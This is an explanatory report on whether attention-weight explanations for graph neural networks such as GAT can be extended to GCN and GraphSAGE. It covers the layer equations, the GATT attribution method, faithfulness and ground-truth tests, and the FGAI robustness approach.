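# Do attention-based explanations of graph neural networks extend to GCN and GraphSAGE?

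## What are graph neural networks, attention weights and faithful explanations?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes, such as papers, people or atoms, and the edges between them. It predicts something about a single node or the whole graph, for instance the topic of a paper from its words and citations. Some of these models, such as the graph attention network (GAT), compute an attention weight for every edge, which sets how strongly one node's information counts when the model processes its neighbour. People often read these weights as an explanation of the prediction, taking the heavily weighted edges to be the ones that mattered. The graph convolutional network (GCN) and GraphSAGE, two older and very common architectures, learn no such weights, so someone who must account for a prediction from one of them has none to inspect.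 *GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) names finance, healthcare and security as fields where the need for explanations is especially strong. Training a GAT on the same data would produce attention weights, but they would describe the GAT and not the model in use. The question is whether similar explanations can be produced for GCN and GraphSAGE, and how far anyone could trust them.

### Message passing

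GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT all work by message passing. Each node starts with a vector of numbers, its features; for a paper these might record which words occur in it. A layer of the network then gives every node a new vector, made from its old one and those of its neighbours. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, write the general update as

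h_i′ = φ( h_i , ⊕_{j ∈ N(i)} ψ(h_i, h_j, e_ij) )

Here h_i is the current vector of node i, h_i′ is its new vector, N(i) is the set of its neighbours, and e_ij holds any features of the edge between i and j. The function ψ produces a message from j to i. The operation ⊕, such as a sum or a mean, merges the messages regardless of their order, and φ combines the result with the node's own vector. All nodes share the same ψ and φ, so a trained layer stores no parameter for any particular edge. This is also true of GAT, which computes its edge weights from the node vectors each time it runs.

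One layer carries information across one edge, two layers across two. After the last layer, a classifier turns the target node's vector into a probability for each class. (To classify a whole graph, the model first pools the vectors of all its nodes.)

A graph of four nodes can illustrate most of what follows. Its undirected edges are t–a, t–b and a–c, and each node has one number as its feature: t = 1, a = 4, b = 0, c = 2. The model has two layers, and we want to explain its prediction for t. Node c is not a neighbour of t, but c's feature enters a's vector in layer one and reaches t through a in layer two.

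Unrolling this process layer by layer gives the computation tree of t. The root is t, and its children are t, a and b, the nodes whose layer-one vectors enter t's final vector. The children of each of these are the nodes whose raw features enter its layer-one vector. Information travels up the tree to t along eight walks: t→t→t, a→t→t, b→t→t, a→a→t, t→a→t, c→a→t, b→b→t and t→b→t. A step from a node to itself stands for the node's own vector, which enters the update in all three architectures. Edge a–c lies on one of the eight walks and edge t–a on four, so "the importance of t–a" combines several uses of the edge. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this tree as the basis of its method for reading GAT's attention weights.

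### The layer equations

An attention weight is a multiplier on the message along one edge in one layer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, wrote down a single layer equation with a slot for it:

h_i′ = σ( Σ_{j ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} α_ij · W h_j )

W is a matrix that the model learns in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For this report, the main difference between the architectures is what they put in the slot α_ij, if they have such a slot at all.

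**GCN.** Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, state the layer in matrix form:

H′ = σ( D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2) H W )

The rows of H are the node vectors. Ã is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of connected nodes, plus a self-loop at each node, and D̃ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees with the self-loops counted in. For a single node this comes to

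h_i′ = σ( Σ_{j ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} 1/√(d_i d_j) · W h_j )

where d_i is the number of i's neighbours plus one. In the example the degrees are t = 3, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2, so the message from a to t carries the coefficient 1/√(3·3) = 1/3. A number does stand in the attention slot, then, but it is a fixed coefficient. Node features do not enter it and training does not change it. Kipf and Welling compute all the coefficients in a pre-processing step, before the model has learned anything. Their reason for this particular normalisation was numerical, since without it a deep stack of layers can make the values explode or vanish. Whether it makes sense to call such a number attention is a separate matter.

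**GraphSAGE.** Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, designed GraphSAGE for graphs that keep growing, where the model must handle nodes it never met in training. A layer merges the neighbours' vectors first, appends the result to the node's own vector, and multiplies the combined vector by a learned matrix. That is the same as giving the node and its neighbours a matrix each, which is how Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, write it. With the nonlinearity added:

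h_i′ = σ( W_1 h_i + W_2 · AGG_{j ∈ N(i)} h_j )

Hamilton and colleagues also rescale each new vector to length one. They tried three options for the aggregator AGG, each of which affects the attention slot differently.

- The mean is (1/|N(i)|) Σ h_j. The slot holds 1/|N(i)|, a fixed coefficient that is equal for all neighbours. Node t has two neighbours, so each gets 1/2.
- Max-pooling sends every neighbour's vector through a small learned network and then takes the largest value in each coordinate: max_j σ(W_pool h_j + b). There is no slot. A neighbour may supply the third coordinate of the result and nothing else, and no single multiplier describes that.
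- The LSTM aggregator is a recurrent network, a type built for sequences, which processes the neighbours one after another in random order. It has no slot either.

Li and colleagues' equation fits even the mean version of GraphSAGE only loosely, because it uses the same W for a node and its neighbours. It matches GraphSAGE-GCN, a variant that averages the node together with its neighbours. The equation therefore doesn't keep the node's own vector separate, which Hamilton and colleagues found significantly improved performance.

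GraphSAGE also samples a fixed number of neighbours uniformly at random in each layer, which limits computation for nodes with thousands of neighbours. The two sample sizes in the main experiments were 25 and 10. An edge outside the sample contributes nothing to that run, and a second run on the same node may use different edges. An explanation of a sampled prediction therefore has to hold the sample fixed or explain a run over the full neighbourhood.

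**GAT.** Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, fill the slot with a learned function of the node vectors. The layer first computes a score for each edge:

e_ij = LeakyReLU( vᵀ · concat(W h_i, W h_j) )

Here v is a learned vector, concat joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones to a fifth of their size. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one over the node and its neighbours:

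α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_{k ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} exp(e_ik)

The last step is the weighted sum:

h_i′ = σ( Σ_{j ∈ N(i) ∪ {i}} α_ij · W h_j )

This α_ij is the attention weight. If a's feature in the example changed from 4 to 5, the weight on the message from a to t could change, whereas in GCN it would stay at 1/3. Most GATs run several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, each with its own W and v, so an edge has one weight for each head in each layer.

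Veličković and colleagues note that their model, unlike GCN, can assign different importance to different nodes in the same neighbourhood. They add that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", as it had in machine translation. Much of the later practice of treating attention as explanation has no more support than this tentative suggestion.

Many of the experiments use a revised version of GAT, called GATv2. In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved that all nodes in the original GAT rank their possible neighbours in the same order, whatever their own features are. They fixed this by moving v outside the nonlinearity: e_ij = vᵀ LeakyReLU(W · concat(h_i, h_j)). They call the defect "static attention", but only the ranking is static. The original GAT's weights still depend on node features, so they are not fixed coefficients.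 Graph transformers, the other large family with attention, can compute weights for every pair of nodes, even those not joined by an edge.

### From a weight to an explanation

Users want an explanation to give each edge an attribution, a score for how much the edge contributed to one particular prediction. Shin and colleagues write this score as φ_ij^v, where v is the target node. An attention weight is not yet such a score, because it doesn't depend on which prediction is being explained. The weight on the message from c to a is the same for a's prediction and t's, although c affects t only through a. Any attention-based explanation therefore needs a rule that combines the weights from all layers and heads into one score per edge for the prediction. Keeping only the edges that score above some threshold gives a small subgraph, and many papers, including *GOAt*, present the explanation as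 such a set of important edges.

A post hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. A self-explainable model learns to produce an explanation along with its prediction. GAT falls between the two because it computes attention weights for every prediction, but its standard training objective rewards only correct labels, not good explanations. Someone who wants to explain a trained GCN without changing it therefore needs a post hoc method.

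In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against trusting an explanation more because it comes from inside the model. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, with the same tests as for any post hoc method. They were writing about language models, where researchers had already long disputed the use of attention weights as explanations.

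Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning the model never used, and they suggest that this may be the worst case. People cannot judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation is an approximation and always loses some information.

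In work on graphs, plausibility has also come to include agreement with a planted ground truth, a pattern that a dataset's creators inserted to determine the labels. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument applies here too, because knowing what a model should have used tells us little about what it did use.

### Testing faithfulness

The usual test is to interfere with the input and watch the output. If the high-scoring edges really carried the prediction, removing them should change it, and keeping only them should leave it roughly as it was. Longa and colleagues put numbers on both halves. Let p(G) be the probability that the model gives to the class in question on the full graph G, and let S be the subgraph that remains when only scores above some threshold count. Then

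sufficiency = average of p(G) − p(S)

comprehensiveness = average of p(G) − p(G without S)

where the average runs over about a hundred thresholds. A good explanation has a low sufficiency value and a comprehensiveness close to 1. For node classification they drop comprehensiveness, because taking S away may take away the very node whose label is at issue. Size matters as well. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, notes that the full input is also a faithful explanation, just a useless one.

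A well-known drawback of deleting edges is that the resulting graph may look like nothing the model saw in training, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because the edge was important. Deleting an edge also changes the weights on the remaining messages. In the example, deleting t–b lowers t's degree in GCN from 3 to 2, which raises the coefficient on the message from a from 1/3 to 1/√6, about 0.41. In mean GraphSAGE, a's share doubles from 1/2 to 1. In GAT, the softmax spreads b's share over the remaining nodes. The test therefore measures the combined effect of losing b and giving the other messages more weight.

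For GAT, Shin and colleagues set one edge's score e_ij to zero before the softmax instead of deleting the edge. The edge therefore keeps some weight, and the weights still add up to one, as in a normal run. This weakens an edge only if its score was positive, because setting a negative score to zero raises it. They do this in turn for every edge that can affect a target node, for 100 randomly chosen targets per dataset, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They then compute the Pearson correlation between these falls and the attribution scores, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and around 0 if the attribution scores are uninformative. They also check how well the attribution scores predict whether the predicted class changes.

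This procedure cannot be applied unchanged to GCN or GraphSAGE, because neither has a pre-softmax attention score to reduce. The tester must instead delete the edge or multiply its message by a factor below one, so a faithfulness figure for a GCN is not directly comparable with Shin and colleagues' figures for GAT.

Such tests need no ground-truth explanations, so they work on real data. The standard example is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links. The model uses 1,433 word features to predict which of seven topics each paper belongs to. Nobody knows which citations should explain a paper's topic, so plausibility, in the sense of a match with a planted pattern, cannot be measured on Cora.

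### Testing plausibility

Researchers build artificial graphs for which the ground-truth explanation is known. BA-Shapes is a random base graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, and the model must classify each node as outside the houses or at the top, middle or bottom of one. The ground truth for a node in a house is that house. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) introduced Infection, a random graph in which some nodes are infected. Each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, so the ground truth is the path from that infected node to the node being classified.

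Longa and colleagues use a smaller version of Infection with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and three labels: infected, one or two steps from an infected node, and further away. The last label is an odd case for any explainer because the evidence for it is the absence of infected nodes within two steps, so the ground truth has to be every path of up to two steps that leads to the target.

These tests nearly always report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly picked ground-truth edge scores higher than a randomly picked edge from outside the ground truth. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the four-node example, if the ground-truth edges t–a and a–c scored 0.6 and 0.2 and t–b scored 0.3, the AUROC would be 0.5, because t–a ranks above t–b but a–c ranks below it. Shin and colleagues compute the AUROC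 over edges. Longa and colleagues first convert edge scores into node scores, by averaging the scores of the edges at each node, so that they can compare explainers that score edges with explainers that score nodes. The two sets of figures are therefore not directly comparable, even where the datasets have the same name.

A high AUROC shows that an explanation found the planted pattern. This is evidence about the model only if the model used that pattern, and *BAGEL* points out that this is not always clear. Longa and colleagues discard every model with a training accuracy below 95 per cent, since a network that has not learned the task cannot have relied on the houses. But an accurate network may still have learned a shortcut. If it recognises the top of a roof from part of the house, a faithful explanation will leave out the remaining edges, which lowers its AUROC.

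## How well do attention weights explain the models that have them?

Extending attention-based explanations to GCN and GraphSAGE makes sense only if they work for GAT. A careful way of combining the attention weights closely matches the original GAT's behaviour on most of the graphs tested, but the same method does much worse for GATv2, the revised version.

### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to get one score per edge is to average its attention weights over all layers and heads. With L layers and K heads, the score for the message from j to i is

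score_ij = (1/LK) · Σ_l Σ_k α_ij^(l,k)

The papers that introduced GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two widely used post hoc methods, both used this average as a baseline. Shin and colleagues argue that the average understates how well attention explains the model, because it ignores how a message gets to the target node.

The four-node graph illustrates the problem. Suppose a two-layer GAT with one head produces the weights in the table below. The rest of t's weight, 0.3 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two, goes to t's own vector. The last column shows GATT, Shin and colleagues' alternative.

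| Message | Layer one | Layer two | Average | GATT score for t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to t | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80 |
| b to t | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| c to a | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

The message from c to a has the highest average weight. But its layer-two weight of 0.8 cannot affect t, because it helps form a's final vector, which the classifier uses only for a's own prediction. The layer-one weight of 0.6 does affect t, but only after layer two scales a's vector by 0.7.

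### GATT: following the weights through the computation tree

Shin and colleagues build GATT on two principles. The first, the "proximity effect", is that edges near the target should tend to score higher because they occur more often in the computation tree. The second, "contribution adjustment", is that an edge's weight should shrink according to the weights on the rest of its message's path to the target.

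The method finds every place in the tree where a message occurs. At each place it multiplies the message's weight by all the weights on the later steps up to the root, and then it adds up the products. Nobody has to build the tree to do this. Let A(l) be the matrix with the layer-l weight α_ij^(l) in row i and column j. The score of the message from j to i, for target v, is

φ_ij^v = Σ_{m=1}^{L} [ A(L) A(L−1) ⋯ A(m+1) ]_vi · α_ij^(m)

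The bracket is the combined weight of all routes from i after layer m to v after the last layer. When m = L, the bracket is empty and counts as the identity matrix, so a last-layer weight enters the sum only if i is the target v, which is why the 0.8 in the table drops out.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the formula with a two-layer GAT trained on Infection. Their target is node 27, and the message from its neighbour, node 40, occurs twice in the tree. It has a weight of 0.25 in layer two and 0.9 in layer one, but the layer-one message must then pass through node 27's self-loop in layer two, which also has a weight of 0.25. The score is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. Averaging the two weights would give 0.575, mostly from the layer-one weight, even though the self-loop reduces that weight by three quarters before the prediction.

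The attention weights entering a node add up to one, so they can be used as probabilities in a random walk down the tree from the target, where the walk takes each branch with probability equal to its weight. A message's GATT score is the expected number of times the walk crosses it.

GATT uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out what the messages contain. In the example, b's feature is 0, so b's message to t in layer one is a zero vector whatever its weight. GATT still gives it a score of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The scores are also the same for every class and never negative, so they don't show whether an edge pushed the model towards its predicted class or away from it.

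However, the method needs no training, random seed or tuning. It took about 15 minutes on 10,000 nodes of Arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, while PGExplainer took nearly 15 hours. A plain gradient method took about four minutes.

### Faithfulness on real graphs

Shin and colleagues' faithfulness test weakens one edge at a time, by setting its score to zero before the softmax, and correlates the fall in the model's confidence with the edge's attribution score. They ran it on four citation networks and on three small networks of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin). These are the Pearson correlations for models with two layers and one head:

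| Dataset | GAT, GATT | GAT, average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In the original GAT, GATT beats averaging the attention weights by a wide margin on every dataset, and it also does so with three layers. Attention in GAT evidently carries information about what the model uses, and averaging hid most of it in earlier comparisons.

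On Arxiv, the largest graph, the Pearson correlation is 0.78, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, is 0.26. A few edges with very high scores and very large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation by themselves, so GATT probably finds the few edges that matter most on Arxiv but orders the rest poorly. That may be good enough for someone who wants a short list of important edges.

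Using more attention heads can also lower the correlation. Shin and colleagues average the weights over the heads before applying GATT. In three-layer GATs, the correlation fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight on Pubmed, and from 0.87 to 0.66 on Citeseer. In two-layer GATs on Cora, it stayed at 0.85. They suggest that a model with many heads may learn to ignore some of them, in which case a plain average would overweight the ignored heads.

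It is harder to tell how much of GATT's success comes from the learned weights and how much from the shape of the tree. Shin and colleagues tested a reduced version that adds up an edge's weights wherever it occurs in the tree, without scaling them by the later steps. On two-layer Cora, it reached a correlation of 0.77, most of the way from 0.18 to 0.85. The scaling matters more in deeper models. On three-layer Pubmed, leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.42. Another reduced version, which keeps the scaling but averages over the occurrences instead of adding them, fell to 0.48 on two-layer Citeseer.

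None of these versions replaces the learned weights with equal ones while keeping the rest of GATT. This is a serious gap for citation graphs, where Li and colleagues found that GAT's weights are close to uniform. If equal weights scored nearly as well on Cora, the 0.85 would mostly reflect the graph around the target, which GCN also has access to.

For GATv2, the correlations are close to zero on most datasets. On Wisconsin with three layers, random scores did slightly better than GATT (0.04 against 0.03). Shin and colleagues put more emphasis on a different measure, the AUROC for predicting whether the model changes its predicted class. On that measure, GATT does well for GATv2 too, scoring 0.96 on Cora with two layers, against 0.62 for the average.

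That figure may rest on very few cases. On Pubmed with a two-layer GATv2, random scores had an AUROC of 0.13 instead of the expected value of about 0.5. A gap that large is likely only if hardly any edges changed a prediction. Those that did would tend to be close to the target, so a method that favors nearby edges would pick them out even if its weights were uninformative.

Shin and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to GATv2's design. They think the original GAT's weights are more predictable because its ranking of neighbours is fixed. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their results for SuperGAT, a variant that scores an edge partly or wholly by the dot product of the two node vectors. Like GATv2, SuperGAT can rank neighbours differently for different nodes, and its two versions reached correlations of only 0.13 and 0.17 on two-layer Cora.

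### What happens when a score is set to zero

There is another possible reason for the GATv2 result, which lies in the test. Zero has no special meaning for a softmax, so setting a negative score to zero strengthens the edge instead of weakening it. If S is the sum of exp(e_ik) over the other nodes that send messages to i, the edge's weight changes as follows:

before: exp(e_ij) / (exp(e_ij) + S)

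after: 1 / (1 + S)

If a node t has scores of 1 for itself, 2 for a and −1 for b, the softmax gives b a weight of 0.035. Setting b's score to zero raises that weight to 0.09, so the test strengthens the edge it was meant to weaken. Adding the same constant to all three original scores doesn't change the weights or the prediction, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but it can greatly change the test's result. If we first add 3 to every score, setting b's score to zero cuts its weight from 0.035 to 0.005. If we first subtract 3 instead, the same step raises b's weight to 0.67.

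Shin and colleagues do not report how many scores were negative, so the following is only an argument about GATv2. In the original GAT, LeakyReLU comes last, so a raw value of −2 becomes −0.4, and setting that to zero multiplies the edge's term in the softmax by about 1.5. In GATv2, the learned vector v comes after LeakyReLU, so nothing shrinks the final score. If that score is −2, setting it to zero multiplies the term by about 7.4. Such an edge starts with a low weight, and so usually a low GATT score, but the test can give it a large influence on the node. The prediction may then change a lot for an edge that GATT correctly scored as unimportant, which would lower the correlation.

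Some evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. One version of SuperGAT multiplies the original GAT score by a number between 0 and 1, which keeps its negative scores small, but its correlation was still only 0.13. Researchers could settle the question by reporting the signs of the scores, or by repeating the GATv2 test with an intervention that always weakens the edge.

Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) compared two other kinds of removal in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* and found that the choice of intervention does change results in GATv2. One kind deletes the edge and lets the model recompute its coefficients or attention weights. The other leaves these unchanged and sets the edge's message to zero. For each model, they ranked the edges once under each kind of removal, using integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients while gradually switching the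 edges on. They then scored both rankings under both kinds of removal.

Di Mauro and colleagues' experiments covered whole-graph classification with models of two to five layers. In 10 of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture that they could report for GCN and GATv2, the result of comparing the rankings depended on the kind of removal used for scoring. In nine, each ranking did better under the kind that had produced it. As a check, they ran the same comparison on GIN, a network that adds up its messages without coefficients, where the two kinds of removal are mathematically equivalent. The results agreed, as they should. They did not test GATT or Shin and colleagues' intervention, but their result makes it risky to treat any single correlation as a measure of an explanation's faithfulness. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin,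 Longa and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness metric and badly on another.

### Planted explanations

Tests against a planted ground truth avoid this difficulty because they involve no intervention. Shin and colleagues used AUROC to compare GATT with seven post hoc methods on BA-Shapes and Infection, using three-layer models. Saliency, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients use the model's gradients. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask learn which edges the model can do without, and FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

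| Method | GAT, BA-Shapes | GAT, Infection | GATv2, BA-Shapes | GATv2, Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.959 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.863 |
| Average attention | 0.798 | 0.879 | 0.788 | 0.472 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.824 | 0.963 | 0.771 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.623 | 0.895 | 0.526 | 0.725 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 | 0.523 | 0.785 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.761 |
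| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.818 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.992 | 0.506 |
| Random | 0.498 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

On BA-Shapes, GATT does well, but attention isn't necessary for a good explanation. Saliency, which is just the gradient of the output and works for any of these networks, matches GATT, and FastDnX outperforms both. Shin and colleagues also noticed that GATT concentrates on the house edges nearest the target. Faber and colleagues had warned about this pattern, since a model may recognise a house from only part of it.

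The Infection dataset gives better evidence for attention. Shin and colleagues used only nodes with a single shortest path to an infected node, so each has one correct explanation. GATT found that path almost perfectly in GAT. If the attention weights had been equal, GATT would have given every edge leading into the target the same score and could not have singled out the one on the path, so the learned weights must carry information about which edge matters.

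GATT's AUROC on Infection drops to 0.863 in GATv2. Poor model accuracy can't explain the drop, since the GATv2 classified 99.9 per cent of the test nodes correctly and the GAT only 92.7 per cent. The zeroed scores can't explain it either, because this test doesn't use them. Attention seems to identify the planted path less accurately in GATv2. However, the AUROCs of GNNExplainer and integrated gradients are also about 0.16 lower in GATv2 than in GAT. Perhaps the GATv2 uses edges outside the path, in which case a faithful explanation should have a lower AUROC.

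Shin and colleagues also extended GATT to whole-graph classification by summing its scores over all target nodes. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, GATT predicted changes of class with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.47 for the average. On a dataset of hospital contacts, where the model must tell doctors from nurses, GATT reached only 0.60, against 0.57 for the average.

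### Attention as explanation beyond GATT

Researchers in language processing have argued about this since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlate poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the comparison was unfair and that attention can still be a useful explanation. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) summarises their view as being that the answer depends on the criteria, such as whether the model performs worse with uniform attention and whether it learns similar weights from different random seeds. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) describes a consensus that attention weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. That is too strong for the original GAT, where GATT's correlations are high, although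 Shin and colleagues did not look for alternative weights that would leave the predictions unchanged. GATT also lacks a control similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with uniform attention.

The softmax is part of the problem. Naber (2023), in *Sparse & Interpretable Graph Attention Networks*, points out that it gives every neighbour some weight, even an irrelevant one, and that the weights must add up to one, so a node cannot ignore all its neighbours. Naber instead uses functions that can set a weight to exactly zero, which requires training a different model.

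Training can also make ordinary attention more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) studies teams of three to five simulated robots that communicate through a single GATv2 layer. In one task, each robot has to reach its own goal without collisions but can't sense the others, so it depends on their messages. The raw attention weights serve as the explanation, since with one layer there are no weights to combine across layers. Kailas and colleagues compared the attention weights with GNNExplainer and GraphMask by removing the explanation subgraph or keeping only that subgraph, and measuring how much the model's output changed.

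They then retrained the models with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a robot concentrates on a few teammates. Attention had not been the best of the three explanation methods without the penalty, but with it, attention gave the best explanations on all the tasks. The penalty had a negligible effect on how well the robots performed. It also doesn't change GATv2's architecture, so a poor result for the model's attention weights is not necessarily inherent to the model.

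*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of attention weight, in graphs with several types of node. The model it studied, HAN, gives a weight to each type of connection, such as two papers sharing an author, as well as to single edges. The study compared the connection-type weights with the importance that post hoc explainers assigned to each type, on two bibliographic datasets and one about films. The two rankings agreed closely in some settings and differed in others, depending on the dataset and on the architecture used within HAN. The post hoc explainers may be wrong too, which weakens the comparison. Still, results from one dataset would be a poor basis for trusting the weights on another.

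### FGAI: making attention stable

Attention weights can also change sharply after a small change to the graph. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats this instability as a failure of faithfulness and proposes a remedy, Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI). FGAI replaces a trained model's attention vector w with a new vector w̃, which the model then uses to make predictions.

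Let V_k(x, x′) be the share of the k largest entries that two vectors have in common. Let y(h, w) be the model's output for a node with features h under attention w, and let D measure the distance between two outputs. FGAI has to meet four conditions:

- Similarity of interpretability: V_k1( w̃(h), w(h) ) ≥ β_1. The new attention picks out mostly the same top edges as the old.
- Stability of interpretability: V_k2( w̃(h), w̃(h) + ρ ) ≥ β_2 for every ρ with ‖ρ‖ ≤ R_1. Small changes to the attention vector leave the top edges mostly the same.
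- Closeness of prediction: D( y(h, w̃), y(h, w) ) ≤ ε_1. The new attention gives nearly the same outputs as the old.
- Stability of prediction: D( y(h, w̃), y(h, w̃ + δ) ) ≤ ε_2 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R_2. Small changes to the attention vector hardly affect the outputs.

The perturbations ρ and δ apply to the attention vector, not the graph. Hu and colleagues reason that any change to the graph will eventually affect the attention vector, so protecting the model there is enough. But the second condition essentially requires a clear gap between the top weights and the others. It doesn't guarantee that a new edge in the graph will change the weights by less than R_1.

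Training turns the conditions into one objective:

min over w̃ of E_h [ D( y(h, w̃), y(h, w) ) + λ_1 L_k1( w, w̃ ) + λ_2 max_{‖δ‖≤R} D( y(h, w̃), y(h, w̃ + δ) ) + λ_3 max_{‖ρ‖≤R} L_k2( w̃, w̃ + ρ ) ]

The overlap V_k jumps whenever two entries swap places, so gradient descent cannot use it. L_k takes its place. It measures how far apart the two vectors are on the top k entries of each:

L_k(w, w̃) = (1/2k) · ( Σ_{i in top k of w} |w_i − w̃_i| + Σ_{i in top k of w̃} |w_i − w̃_i| )

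Training is a minimax problem. Each round first searches within the allowed radius for the δ and ρ that increase the loss most, then adjusts w̃ to reduce the total loss at those values.

To test the result, Hu and colleagues attached 20 new nodes to each graph by random edges and optimised the new nodes' features to disrupt the model as much as possible. The table gives F1 scores before and after this attack on Amazon-Photo, a network of 7,650 products. Each node has one label, so the F1 score they use equals the share of nodes the model classifies correctly. Adversarial training, a standard defence, trains a model under deliberately harmful perturbations.

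| Model | Unmodified | Adversarial training | FGAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.87 → 0.86 |
| GATv2 | 0.80 → 0.37 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.83 |
| Graph transformer | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.88 → 0.87 |

FGAI kept all three models accurate and reduced the shift in GAT's attention weights under attack to about a fifth of its former size. Adversarial training reduced that shift almost as much, and it gave GATv2 higher F1 scores than FGAI did. But FGAI worked on all three architectures, while adversarial training severely degraded the graph transformer.

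The robustness depends little on the terms that concern the explanation. Versions of FGAI for GAT with only one of the three λ terms still scored at least 0.81 after the attack, and removing the term that keeps the top edges similar to the original ones barely changed the scores. In the experiments, k was about half the number of edges in the graph, so the similarity condition applies to which edges rank in the top half and does little to constrain the short list that a user would look at.

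Stability is useful, but a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. Attention that gave every neighbour an equal weight would have a perfectly stable ranking and explain nothing. A faithful explanation should also change when the model starts to rely on different edges. After the attack, the unmodified GAT misclassified most of the nodes in Amazon-Photo, and its shifted attention may have accurately reflected a model that the new nodes had disrupted. FGAI makes the model more robust, which is valuable, but the first condition ties its explanations to the old attention weights. If those were misleading on the original graph, the new ones will tend to be misleading too.

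Hu and colleagues did run a test closer to faithfulness. They ranked all edges by attention weight and deleted up to half of them, from the top or from the bottom. For the unmodified GAT on the original Amazon-Photo graph, the share of correctly classified nodes that stayed correct fell by about 13 percentage points for every 10 per cent of edges deleted from the top, and by about 4 points from the bottom. With FGAI the figures were 12 and 3, so FGAI barely changed how well attention separated important edges from unimportant ones. After the attack, FGAI's figures stayed about the same, while the unmodified GAT became more accurate as its low-weight edges were deleted, possibly because they included some of the harmful edges the attack had added.

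Even the gap between 13 and 4 is weaker evidence than it seems. Attention weights add up to one at each node, so a node with a single neighbour might give it a weight of about 0.5, while a node with 99 neighbours can give each only about 0.01 on average. Deleting the edges with the highest weights in the whole graph therefore tends to cut off poorly connected nodes, while deleting those with the lowest weights takes edges from nodes that have plenty left. Equal weights would produce at least part of this gap, but Hu and colleagues do not include them as a baseline.

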